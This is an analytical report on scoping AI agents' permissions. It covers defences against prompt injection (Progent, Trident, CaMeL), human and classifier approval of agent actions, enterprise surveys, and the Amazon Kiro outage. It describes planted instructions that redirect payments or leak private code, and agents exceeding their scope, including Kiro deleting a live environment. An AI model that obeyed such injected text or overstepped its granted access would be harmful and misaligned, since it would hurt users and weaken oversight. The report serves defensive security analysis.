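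Permissions that fit a task exactly don't make the task safe. Suppose a criminal emails the payments office a false invoice and the clerk tells her agent to pay it. A system that worked out the agent's permissions correctly would let it do only what the task needs, which is to read the invoice and create one payment. PAuth would also ask the clerk to confirm the account number, because her request did not include it. If she copied the number from the invoice, the payment would still go through.

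## What happens when an agent needs more access midway?

An agent that finds it needs another permission midway through a task must get it or leave the task unfinished. Several systems now let an agent gain access as it works while limiting an attacker's control over what it gains, but most still refer some requests to a person. People are bad at reviewing these requests. In one experiment, 1,053 testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, while software checking the same commands let through 11%.

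### A payee named only in an email

*Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user whose manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email about a team event. The user asks an agent to deal with the caterer's requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it has finished. Nobody knows whom the agent must pay or what else the caterer wants until someone or something reads the email. If the employer fixes the agent's permissions beforehand, it can either leave out payments, so the agent can't finish, or allow payments to anyone, so a line of planted text can redirect the money.

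Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, count any action beyond the minimum a task requires as excess, but concede that this minimum is often unknown in advance. How much is unknown depends on the request. "Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies everything. The request about the caterer specifies who sent the email and which account pays, but not what to do. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies almost nothing, and is the kind of request Conseca failed to handle.

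An agent that never adapts its plan is safe but not very useful. CaMeL, an earlier system, writes a complete program for the task before it reads any outside text. *Trident* tested it on 45 tasks, 43 of which required getting part of the plan from an email or document. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed fewer than one task in ten. In almost half of its runs with one model, its rules blocked a harmless step because the step depended on outside text.

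### Narrowing freely, asking to widen

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let an agent's permissions change during the task but treat additions and removals differently. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of rules, each naming a tool and the details the agent may use with it. After a step, the model can propose a new list, and ordinary software compares the two. If *A* is the set of actions the old list allows and *A′* the set the new list allows, the change takes effect at once when

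*A′* ⊆ *A*

because the agent can then do nothing it could not do before. Any other change needs approval.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read more emails and post messages. Someone has to approve this wider access. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the software automatically narrows the posting rule to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the instruction fools the model into proposing a rule that allows this, the comparison identifies that the new rule would widen access.

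Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, while agents completed about as many tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every widening of the agent's permissions. When the researchers froze the rules at the start, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, so automatic narrowing blocked more attacks than the careless approvals let through. When a person reviewed every widening, no attacks succeeded.

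Only 6% of the proposed changes widened the agent's access, which Shi and colleagues take to mean that approval takes little human effort. But that percentage doesn't measure how often a person has to stop and decide. When *Trident* ran Progent on the same benchmark with other models, Progent requested approval more than once per task on average.

AgentDojo is also an easy test of this problem, since only 20 of its 97 tasks depend on what the agent reads. *Trident* therefore introduced ReplanInject, the set of 45 tasks that CaMeL failed. The attacks in ReplanInject are planted in the text the agent has to use.

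### Rules with a blank to fill in

Trident divides the work among three language models. A planner chooses the agent's actions without access to the email, which goes to a reader that cannot act. A rule-writer receives only the user's request, the employer's policy and the list of tools, and it finishes before the reader opens the email.

The rule-writer can't know the payee, so it selects a template from the employer's policy that leaves a blank for the account number θ:

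pay θ once, if θ comes from the firm's supplier records and the amount is at most $5,000

The reader picks which of the three suppliers on file sent the invoice, and ordinary software fills in θ from that supplier's record. A line in the email announcing new bank details has no effect, because the software takes the account number from the records. The false invoice at the end of the previous section would fail for the same reason, unless the criminal posed as an existing supplier, in which case the money would go to the real supplier's account. No trusted record gives the amount, however, so a false figure of up to $5,000 would get through.

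The planner still has to learn something from the email, and Trident measures how much. An answer with *n* possible values counts as log₂ *n* bits. "Is there an invoice?" has two possible answers, so it counts as 1 bit, and "which of the three suppliers?" has three, so it counts as about 1.58 bits. Together, the two answers let an attacker choose among at most 2 × 3 = 6 courses of action. In general, a limit of *B* bits allows no more than 2^*B* courses of action.

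This guarantee has been proved mathematically, but it helped little in the tests. The median run on ReplanInject used at least 19 bits on such answers, enough to choose among more than 500,000 courses of action. The researchers had set the limit too high to stop anything, and they credit the results to the hidden text, the rules and the user's review.

If the agent needs something the rules do not cover, the user sees the exact action and can approve it once. For example, the caterer might ask for a small damage fee, which would be a second payment. But the user cannot approve anything the employer's policy forbids, such as paying an account that is not on file.

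The ReplanInject results below cover four language models, except that CaMeL ran with only two:

| | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves everything | Attacks that succeed if the user refuses every request naming the attacker's target | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20–68% | 13–68% | 13–68% | 0 |
| CaMeL | 9–10% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Progent | 34–69% | 7–42% | 6–12% | 1.2–3.3 |
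| Trident | 54–74% | 3–5% | 0% | 0.9–1.3 |

Some attacks on Progent succeeded even when the user was vigilant, probably because an approved rule can be broad enough to cover the attacker's account without naming it. Trident prompts the user about a single action with all its details, so the user at least has a chance to notice the attacker's account.

On AgentDojo, Progent completed 62–85% of tasks under attack and Trident completed 64–84%. When every request was approved, up to 4.6% of attacks succeeded against Progent and at most 0.1% against Trident.

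Trident's designers also built the ReplanInject benchmark, so it may favour their system. FIDES, a rival system that also asks for approvals, completed more of the ReplanInject tasks than Trident with one of the two models it ran on, though it asked for approval more often. The researchers avoided the newest models because these resist the attacks planted in such benchmarks, so the "no defence" row overstates the danger to an agent that uses one.

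Cases like the caterer's email remain hard even for Trident, which completed only 22–41% of the 18 tasks where the text determined which actions to take when it was under attack. Of the 48 failed runs the researchers read, most came from ordinary model mistakes, such as choosing the wrong record, and only one failed because the planner lacked access to text it needed. With GPT-4.1, one of the four models, Trident also cost 3.8 times as much to run as Progent on ReplanInject.

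### Asking again after a refusal

The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, has a simpler method. Under its current rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), an agent's software starts with a token for the permissions the agent will probably need. If the token only allows the agent to read files and the agent tries to change one, the tool's server refuses and names the missing permission. The software then requests a new token with more access, which is called a step-up request, and tries again.

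The new token covers everything the software had previously requested as well as the missing permission:

*H*(new) = *H*(old) ∪ *R*

where *R* is what the server asked for. The old permissions stay because the server lists only what the current step needs, and a token limited to that could stop the agent from doing the next one. The server should also name everything a step requires at once, so that the user doesn't face a series of requests for a single action.

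The standard lets each service decide who approves the new token. There are no published results on how often agents complete tasks or attacks succeed under it, and any such results would depend on the approver. The step-up procedure also doesn't remove a permission once the agent has finished with it.

### Charging for access by the minute

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, would give the agent a reason to return permissions early. An agent starts each task with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit its owner sets in advance. Each addition is a lease that expires, in their example after at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each minute the agent holds a lease uses up part of a budget that refills over time, whereas earlier schemes charged employees for each use.

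The price depends on how much the permission can change. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and changing settings or other people's access as 9. It also depends on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. In the example, an agent may not combine untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, the system multiplies the price by

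1/(1 − φ)

With one of the three elements, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. With all three, it would be infinite, and the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

Their agent has to fix a program in a public code repository. It has already read public comments, which are untrusted text, so the multiplier starts at 1.5. Reading the code therefore costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element, so reading and writing together would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. The agent first reads the code to find the fault and asks for write access only when it is ready to make the change:

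| Minutes | Access held | Units per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| Next 6 | Read and write | 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

The rate rises to 14 instead of 12 because a repeated request adds slightly more. Taking both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have come to 12 × 20 = 240 units.

Most of that reduction comes from returning the access early. If the agent had taken both permissions at the start but returned them after the same 12 minutes, the total would have been 144 units. Returning them early therefore removes 96 units, and waiting to ask for write access removes another 51.

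Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight private repositories, but its budget can't cover a ninth. It asks twice for permission to publish, and the system refuses both times because the agent has already handled untrusted text and private data. The second refusal comes even though the agent has lost its access to the private code, because it may still remember what it read. The rule against combining untrusted text, private data and publishing kept the code private, while the budget only limited how much the agent could read and for how long.

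This proposal has no measured results. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they call it an open question whether agents would respond to prices. An agent has no reason of its own to save units, so its builder would have to train or instruct it to do so. The ban could also block legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

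### Do people notice a bad request?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts from the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Neither number proves that users were inattentive. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a user who catches every dangerous one will approve 99.9%, and a user who reads nothing will approve 100%. A careful user would also approve 97% if the agent asked for something unwanted 3% of the time. To detect inattention, someone has to insert requests known to be bad and count how many of them users approve.

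Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%, but it may overstate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may be due to quick clickers making up more of the people who got that far. Anthropic sells the software that replaces the prompts, and it published the results when it made that software the default. Even if real users caught three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

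If users behaved like these testers, Trident's results would be close to those in the column where the user approves everything. Its remaining protection would come mainly from the employer's policy and from hiding the email from the planner.

Reading a request does not always help either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8% said they checked which file a request named and 25.2% focused on the command or title. But a short command can run a long program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files involved prompts that did not explain what the command would do. One prompt was for an ordinary-looking setup script, and approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

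People can also check an agent's work and still be wrong about it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident, because they had run general checks that could not have revealed it. The participants were judging finished work instead of permissions, but someone approving an access request has a similar problem when the danger isn't visible in the request.

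Clearer requests would probably help approvers catch attacks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when they read a description generated from the action itself. Nobody has repeated the test with people.

Software could also learn what each user would approve. It would need more than a record of which types of permission a user accepts, because *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people accept or refuse the same permission depending on the task, the files it covers and where the agent is working. Past approvals are also poor training data if users gave them without reading. Software trained on the testers' clicks would learn to approve dangerous commands, just as models trained on managers' access reviews first learned to approve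 almost everything.

### Letting software approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A fast filter screens other actions for anything suspicious, and a slower stage reasons about those the filter stops. The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's next action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

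When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to finish. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. In a March test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

Its rate of missed dangers varies much more. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to manage servers and software, with a far worse result than any of Anthropic's:

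| Dangerous actions | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request, March | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, March | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands from the experiment with testers, August | 1,053 | 11% |
| Ambiguous requests described by Machine Heart | 128 | 81% |

The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

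The ambiguous cases are difficult for the same reason. The user's words do not make clear what the agent may do. In addition, many of the risky changes were edits to project files, which auto mode does not check. The classifier is therefore good at catching commands that look dangerous but poor at working out limits that nobody wrote down. Permission checkers in other coding agents share this weakness.

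Having a person review commands alongside the classifier would have made almost no difference in Anthropic's experiment. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and they approved 800 that it caught.

An agent could also decide whether to accept a permission request, as some phone agents do when a pop-up appears. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested instructions telling such agents to check whether the task needed the permission. A short instruction made the more permissive models grant far fewer unneeded permissions, but two of the four models also refused more needed ones. A stricter set of steps nearly eliminated unneeded grants in all the models but also caused many more wrong refusals.

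### A thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each perform 20 tasks a day, and it works out their permissions with Noyan's system, which withheld something necessary in 23% of tasks. If each of those tasks leads to one request, people have to deal with

1,000 × 20 × 0.23 = 4,600 requests a day

At 30 seconds per request, review would take about 38 hours a day, or nearly five people working full time. Trident issued about one approval request for every two tasks on AgentDojo. At that rate, the company would have 10,000 requests a day, which would take 83 hours to review.

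The company can reduce the review time by batching requests from similar tasks. At one minute per group of ten, the 4,600 requests take less than eight hours. But a careless decision then affects ten tasks, and some agents have to wait for their group to fill. In Parkinson and colleagues' simulated attack, batching also made the danger easier to see, because the owner received one request for 22 private repositories during a routine summary instead of 22 separate requests.

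Another way to batch approvals is to approve a whole plan, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several existing systems that work this way. Users seem to take plans more seriously than single commands, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Some of those rejections must have been because users wanted a different approach, not because they were worried about safety. Like permissions fixed at the start, a plan approved at the start can't include a payment that only the caterer's email mentions.

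Automatic approval saves the most time. Suppose 1% of the 4,600 requests, or 46, are dangerous:

| Who decides | Dangerous requests approved | Time spent by people |
|---|---|---|
| People as attentive as the testers | 40 | 38 hours |
| A classifier that misses 11% | 5 | About half an hour |
| A classifier that misses 81% | 37 | About 13 minutes |

The last column assumes that a person reviews every request the classifier blocks, including the 0.4% of harmless requests it blocks by mistake. With the better classifier, about 41 of the 59 blocked requests would be dangerous, so the reviewer might read them more carefully than the testers did. The error rates come from coding commands and could differ for requests to pay suppliers or open customer records.

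### How widening becomes permission creep

The easiest way for a user to stop repeated requests is to make an approval permanent. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some of the rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

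Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. Those rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Permanent approvals can look like an improvement because an agent makes fewer requests as its access grows. At a 23% rate of missing permissions, an agent with 20 tasks a day would ask for access four or five times on its first day, then less often as approvals accumulated. An employer that counted only requests might conclude that it had finally got the agent's permissions right. Step-up requests could have the same effect if the agent's software keeps its list of permissions from one task to the next.

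Expiry prevents this build-up. When a task ends, Trident discards any rules the user added, and elastic least privilege ends each lease automatically. But the same requests then return the next day, along with the 38 hours of review.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest adding a permission to an agent's baseline if the agent has needed it in a large enough share of recent tasks, and removing it if the agent stops using it. An owner would decide each case. Suppose the agent needs to send email in eight tasks out of ten. Adding that permission to the baseline would avoid eight requests, but the agent could also send email in the other two tasks, and it might read an attacker's message during one of them.

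Parkinson and colleagues warn that such additions can each be reasonable and still add up to excess access. The owner would also be doing much the same job as a manager in an access review, and would have the same reasons to approve.

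## How do organisations set agents' permissions now, and what has gone wrong?

Many organisations run agents on existing accounts, so the agents inherit the excess access that employees and older software had built up. In a 2026 survey of large organisations, about a third said they gave each agent only the access it needed. In a well-documented accident at Amazon, a coding agent disrupted a service while using an engineer's access, which was broader than the company had intended.

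### Whose access does an agent use?

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Aembit, which sells access software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents could choose several answers when asked whose identity their agents use:

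| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload account | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Not sure | 12% |

An agent that uses an employee's login gets all of that employee's excess access. Suppose the promoted payments clerk, who holds eleven permissions, asks an agent to list the unpaid invoices. The agent only needs to read invoices, but with her login it can also change a supplier's bank details, create a payment and approve it. According to Oso and Cyera, employees use about 4% of their permissions, so the agent will often have permissions that its user has never used.

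A shared login also makes excess permissions harder to find. If the log records the agent's actions under the clerk's name, a permission that only the agent has used will look like one she needs, and automatic trimming will leave it in place. In Baron's survey, 32% of organisations could distinguish "very clearly" between what agents did and what people did. The report's summary says that the other 68% "cannot clearly distinguish" them, but that group includes everyone who chose a weaker answer than "very clearly".

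A service account is an account for software instead of a person. If several agents share one, it has to hold every permission that any of them needs:

*H* = *N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₖ

Suppose five agents share an account and each needs four permissions that the others don't. The account holds 20, so each agent has 16 more than it needs. When the company retires one agent, an administrator can't safely remove its four permissions without checking that the other four agents don't use them. Changing the account's password could interrupt all the remaining agents.

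An agent with its own identity inherits no permissions, so somebody has to choose them. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes a common mistake, which causes permission creep even though the agent never changes jobs. A team gives a new agent a broad read-only role because that is quick and the agent only has to read. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so they add broader write access than it needs and move on.

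A dedicated identity can also give people access they shouldn't have. If an agent for the whole finance department can read salaries, a junior clerk might learn a colleague's salary by asking it. An employer can prevent this by allowing the agent to do only what both it and the person asking may do:

*H*(allowed) = *H*(agent) ∩ *H*(user)

If the payments clerk uses an agent that may only read invoices and supplier records, the agent can't do the other nine things on her list. If the junior clerk asked an agent to look up a salary, the request would fail because the clerk has no permission to read it.

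Few organisations seem to rely on the agent's own permissions. When Baron asked what typically determines an agent's access, 18% of respondents chose the agent's own permissions, 23% the permissions of the person making the request, 25% fixed rules or automation logic, and 11% a shared account. Just over half said their agents at least sometimes inherited access meant for a person or another system.

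Letting an agent use an existing account saves work. Of the respondents who could estimate how long it takes to set up and maintain a typical agent's login arrangements, 40% said four days or more. At $80 an hour, four days of work costs $2,560 per agent, while reusing an account costs almost nothing at first. A team that wants to try an agent for a week has little reason to pay for separate login arrangements.

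### Confident, but without least privilege

The most quoted survey on agents' permissions comes from Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an industry analyst firm. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege. At least 61% must therefore have been confident without applying least privilege.

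EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more employees that were using or evaluating agents. Cequence, which sells software for controlling agents, sponsored the survey. Its press release described 94% as "confident" and left out the words "at least somewhat", which makes the contrast sharper. Nobody inspected the agents' permissions, so the survey can't establish how many of the confident respondents were wrong. Some may have been right, because a company might give an agent standing access that happens to fit the agent's work.

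Baron found almost the opposite opinion, with 74% of respondents agreeing that AI agents often receive more access than their tasks require, although most of them agreed only "somewhat". The wording probably explains part of the difference, because people find it easier to agree that agents often have too much access than to admit that their own do. The respondents also differed, as EMA surveyed leaders such as chief information officers, who may have approved the agents themselves. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), chief information or technology officers approved agent deployments at 54.5% of the organisations and security chiefs at 15.8%.

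EMA's question about timing is more informative than its question about confidence because it covers what organisations do. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports that about 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, 38% relied on periodic policy reviews, and 21% relied on standing permissions. A periodic review can't set permissions for each task, since an agent may complete thousands of tasks between reviews.

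A larger survey, by the security company Illumio, found a similar difference between what organisations believe and what they do. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 69% of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed, across ten markets, said limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only 25% named an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than named any other control. The true share with such limits may be higher, because an organisation could have them and still consider two other controls more important.

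*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of the organisations let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. This includes organisations that still require approval for other actions, so one that now lets an agent reset passwords but still approves every payment would count. Respondents were also much less positive when the question was more precise. While 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI uses their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

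More worryingly, 26% said they were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access without supervision. An agent that can grant a permission can in effect use it, by granting it to itself or to another agent. A least-privilege list for such an agent would therefore have to include every permission it can grant.

Illumio sells software that divides networks into separately protected parts, so it benefits if customers worry about agents with too much access. Its vice president of industry strategy, Raghu Nandakumara, gave Zorz a plausible reason for the missing limits. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. So organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.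 Microsoft similarly warns against giving an agent administrator rights to get a trial moving, because teams tend not to reduce those rights once the agent works.

Written rules are much more common than enforced ones. In a survey by Delinea, another seller of access software, 99.7% of IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents could access. Only about 51% said their organisation checked access against that policy in real time, according to Campus Technology's *Survey Reveals Data Governance Enforcement Gap for Agentic AI Tools* (2026).

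Sellers of security products can make the shortage of controls look worse by counting only specialised tools. *SailPoint warns of 40-to-1 gap in AI agent security* (Sugue, 2026) reports SailPoint's finding that, among the organisations of 340 senior leaders, 79% ran agents in production but only 2% had identity tools designed specifically to govern them. SailPoint announced new products for governing agents at the same time. A company can also restrict an agent with ordinary access controls, so the 2% figure is weak evidence of how much access agents have.

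### How often do agents exceed their limits?

Surveys that ask about incidents give very different answers, partly because they count different things:

| Survey | Sponsor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMA | Cequence | 202 | 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope |
| Illumio | Illumio | 1,100 | 76% had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Zenity | – | 8% said agents never exceed their intended permissions |
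| Economist Enterprise | Rubrik | 804 | 98% reported an incident |

Every sponsor in the table sells security products. EMA's 65% combines the about 29% of organisations that reported a measurable effect, such as exposed data or disruption, with the 36% that caught the agent before it did harm. The most common problem in Illumio's survey, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if someone had followed it. An agent with no permissions could make such a recommendation. Access problems were less common. According to Lagonsin, 26% said an AI tool had connected to a system without security approval, and 24% said AI had accessed data it should not have reached.

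The percentages also depend on how many agents each organisation has. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of exceeding its limits in a given year, independently of the others. An organisation with *n* agents will then see at least one such case with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That is 18% for an organisation with ten agents, 64% for one with 50 and 98% for one with 200. All the companies in Economist Enterprise's sample had agents in operation and annual revenue of at least $500 million, so they may have had more agents than most companies. Surveys would be more useful if they reported how many agents there were, how many exceeded their limits and over what period.

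An agent can also exceed its intended scope using only the access it needs. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs permission to issue refunds but issues hundreds of them. The example is sound, although Dasher is vice president of marketing at Cequence and uses it to argue for monitoring agents' behaviour, which Cequence's product does.

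EMA's data don show that the growing gap between standing permissions and what tasks need is the "direct mechanism" behind the 65%, as its report claims. To test this, EMA would have to compare organisations that use standing permissions with similar ones that don't, and allow for the number of agents each has. At least 58% of its respondents were confident that their agents had no excess access and also reported an agent acting out of scope. Some may have been wrong about the access, but others may have had an agent that misused access it needed.

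### What measurements of real agent software show

Measuring agent software directly avoids relying on what executives believe. Wu and colleagues' program, SkillScope, found excessive actions in 9.6% of downloadable skills. They began with 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and removed duplicates and unavailable ones. SkillScope compared what each remaining skill did with its stated purpose and flagged 8,328 as suspicious. When it ran those on tasks, it confirmed only about four-fifths of them, which suggests that a skill shouldn't be judged by its code alone.

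The 9.6% may be too high. Wu and colleagues checked the program on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them excessive, and it scored 94.5% on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. Suppose this means it misses about 5% of excessive skills and wrongly flags about 5% of harmless ones. False alarms matter more in the marketplaces, where harmless skills greatly outnumber excessive ones. If *x* is the true share of excessive skills, the share the program flags is

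0.95*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.096

so *x* is about 5%, or roughly half the reported figure. If the program's mistakes were mostly missed cases, the true share would be closer to 10%. Either way, thousands of skills would do more than their users asked.

The count weights every skill equally, however few people download it, so it does not show how often companies' agents run excessive skills. Still, skills are a source of excess that has no close equivalent among employees. A skill's publisher may be malicious or careless, and once a company installs the skill, it can use whatever access the agent has. An agent on an employee's login could therefore carry out a stranger's excessive instructions using access that the employee doesn't need.

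Wu and colleagues' program can also repair many of the skills by rewriting them so that an excessive action runs only when the task calls for it. This removed 89% of the excessive actions in their test, and every task they evaluated still finished. That is better evidence for task-scoped limits than any of the surveys, though a company would have to run the program on each skill before installing it.

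Companies can instead restrict what agents connect to. In EMA's survey, 56% of organisations allowed connections through the Model Context Protocol only to an approved list of tools, and 14% allowed any connection. According to Cequence, 49% of those with a list had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it, or just over a quarter of all the organisations surveyed. Approving connections also gives companies only coarse control, because one connection can offer dozens of tools and may request more access than those tools need.

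Oso and Cyera have measured how much of their access employees use, but there seems to be no comparable public measurement for companies' agents. Companies that give agents their own identities could produce one from their logs. Those that let agents use employees' logins would first have to separate the agents' activity from the employees'.

### The Amazon Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times later reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. The Financial Times cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

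Amazon says the affected service was Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' spending on its cloud. The Decoder reports that the outage affected one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China and did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false".

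The agent inherited the access of the engineer overseeing it, and Amazon told the Financial Times that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, such changes normally require several people's approval, but the extra permissions let the agent make the deletion without it.

Amazon blamed the access settings, not the AI. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. One of the Financial Times's sources disagreed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes this person as saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely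 foreseeable". Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but pointed out that an AI agent had made this one.

Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to blame a setting rather than the product. The newspaper's sources may also have had a reason to blame Kiro. Some Amazon engineers reportedly resented being steered towards it when they preferred rival tools, though nobody has shown that the sources were among them.

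The two explanations are compatible, because the outage required both access that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose to delete. The engineer may have held the extra permissions for some time without causing harm, as employees with excess access usually do. One outage can't show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people. Amazon could help settle this by publishing how many serious errors agents and employees each make per thousand changes to live systems.

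Task-scoped permissions might have prevented the outage, depending on what the repair needed. The public accounts describe the task only as resolving an issue. If the repair needed only a few settings changed, the permissions could have left out deletion, and that would have stopped the agent. But if a system had set the permissions from the agent's own plan, as MiniScope does, the plan would have included the deletion, and the engineer would have had to notice the danger and refuse.

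Removing the engineer's extra permissions would probably have been enough, since the usual approvals would then have applied. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This protects against mistakes by people as well as agents, but it delays each request and works only if the reviewers read what they approve.

The attack on the GitHub user in Parkinson and colleagues' example is a clearer case for task-scoped permissions, because a narrower token would have stopped it whatever the agent did.

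### Agents that nobody owns

When an employee leaves, personnel records can trigger the closure of their account, but nothing similar happens when a team stops using an agent. Respondents to EMA's survey had dropped or indefinitely paused about 30% of their agent pilots, and many of those agents kept credentials and access to live systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Security concerns were a major factor in nearly half of the cases. Some organisations may therefore have stopped using an agent because it seemed unsafe but left its access open.

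An organisation can't remove access from agents it doesn't know about. In EMA's survey, 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents. SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* reports that Pathlock, another seller of access software, surveyed 286 decision-makers in May 2026 and found that 51% were not confident they knew all the agents in their systems. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that in a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 people for Token Security, 82% of organisations had agents they did not know about and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. All three surveys suggest that many organisations don't know which agents they have, although the sponsors all sell products meant to address the problem.

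Even known agents often have no owner. In its survey with Zenity, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 15% of organisations had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. Without an owner, nobody can tell an administrator what an agent is for or when it can be switched off. Organisations also differ in who is mainly responsible for agents' access overall. Baron found that it was the security team in 28% of organisations, developers in 21% and the IT department in 19%. The team that manages identities and access for everyone else was responsible in only 9%, and another 9% had no clear owner.

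An old agent's password or key may also keep working for years. A third of Baron's respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said rarely or never. Strata reports that in an earlier survey by the same association, 44% of organisations gave their agents static keys, which work until somebody replaces them, and 43% used usernames and passwords. Only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person.

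Running an agent on an employee's login creates another problem when the employee leaves, because closing the account stops the agent. A manager who depends on the agent has a reason to ask IT to keep the account open. If IT agrees, the former employee's access stays open too.

These surveys show that many organisations have lost track of their agents, but there are no good data on how many abandoned agents still have working credentials. An employer could find out by temporarily disabling every agent credential that has no named owner and seeing who complains. It would have to do this carefully, since disabling a credential that is still in use might disrupt service to customers.

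### What guidance asks for

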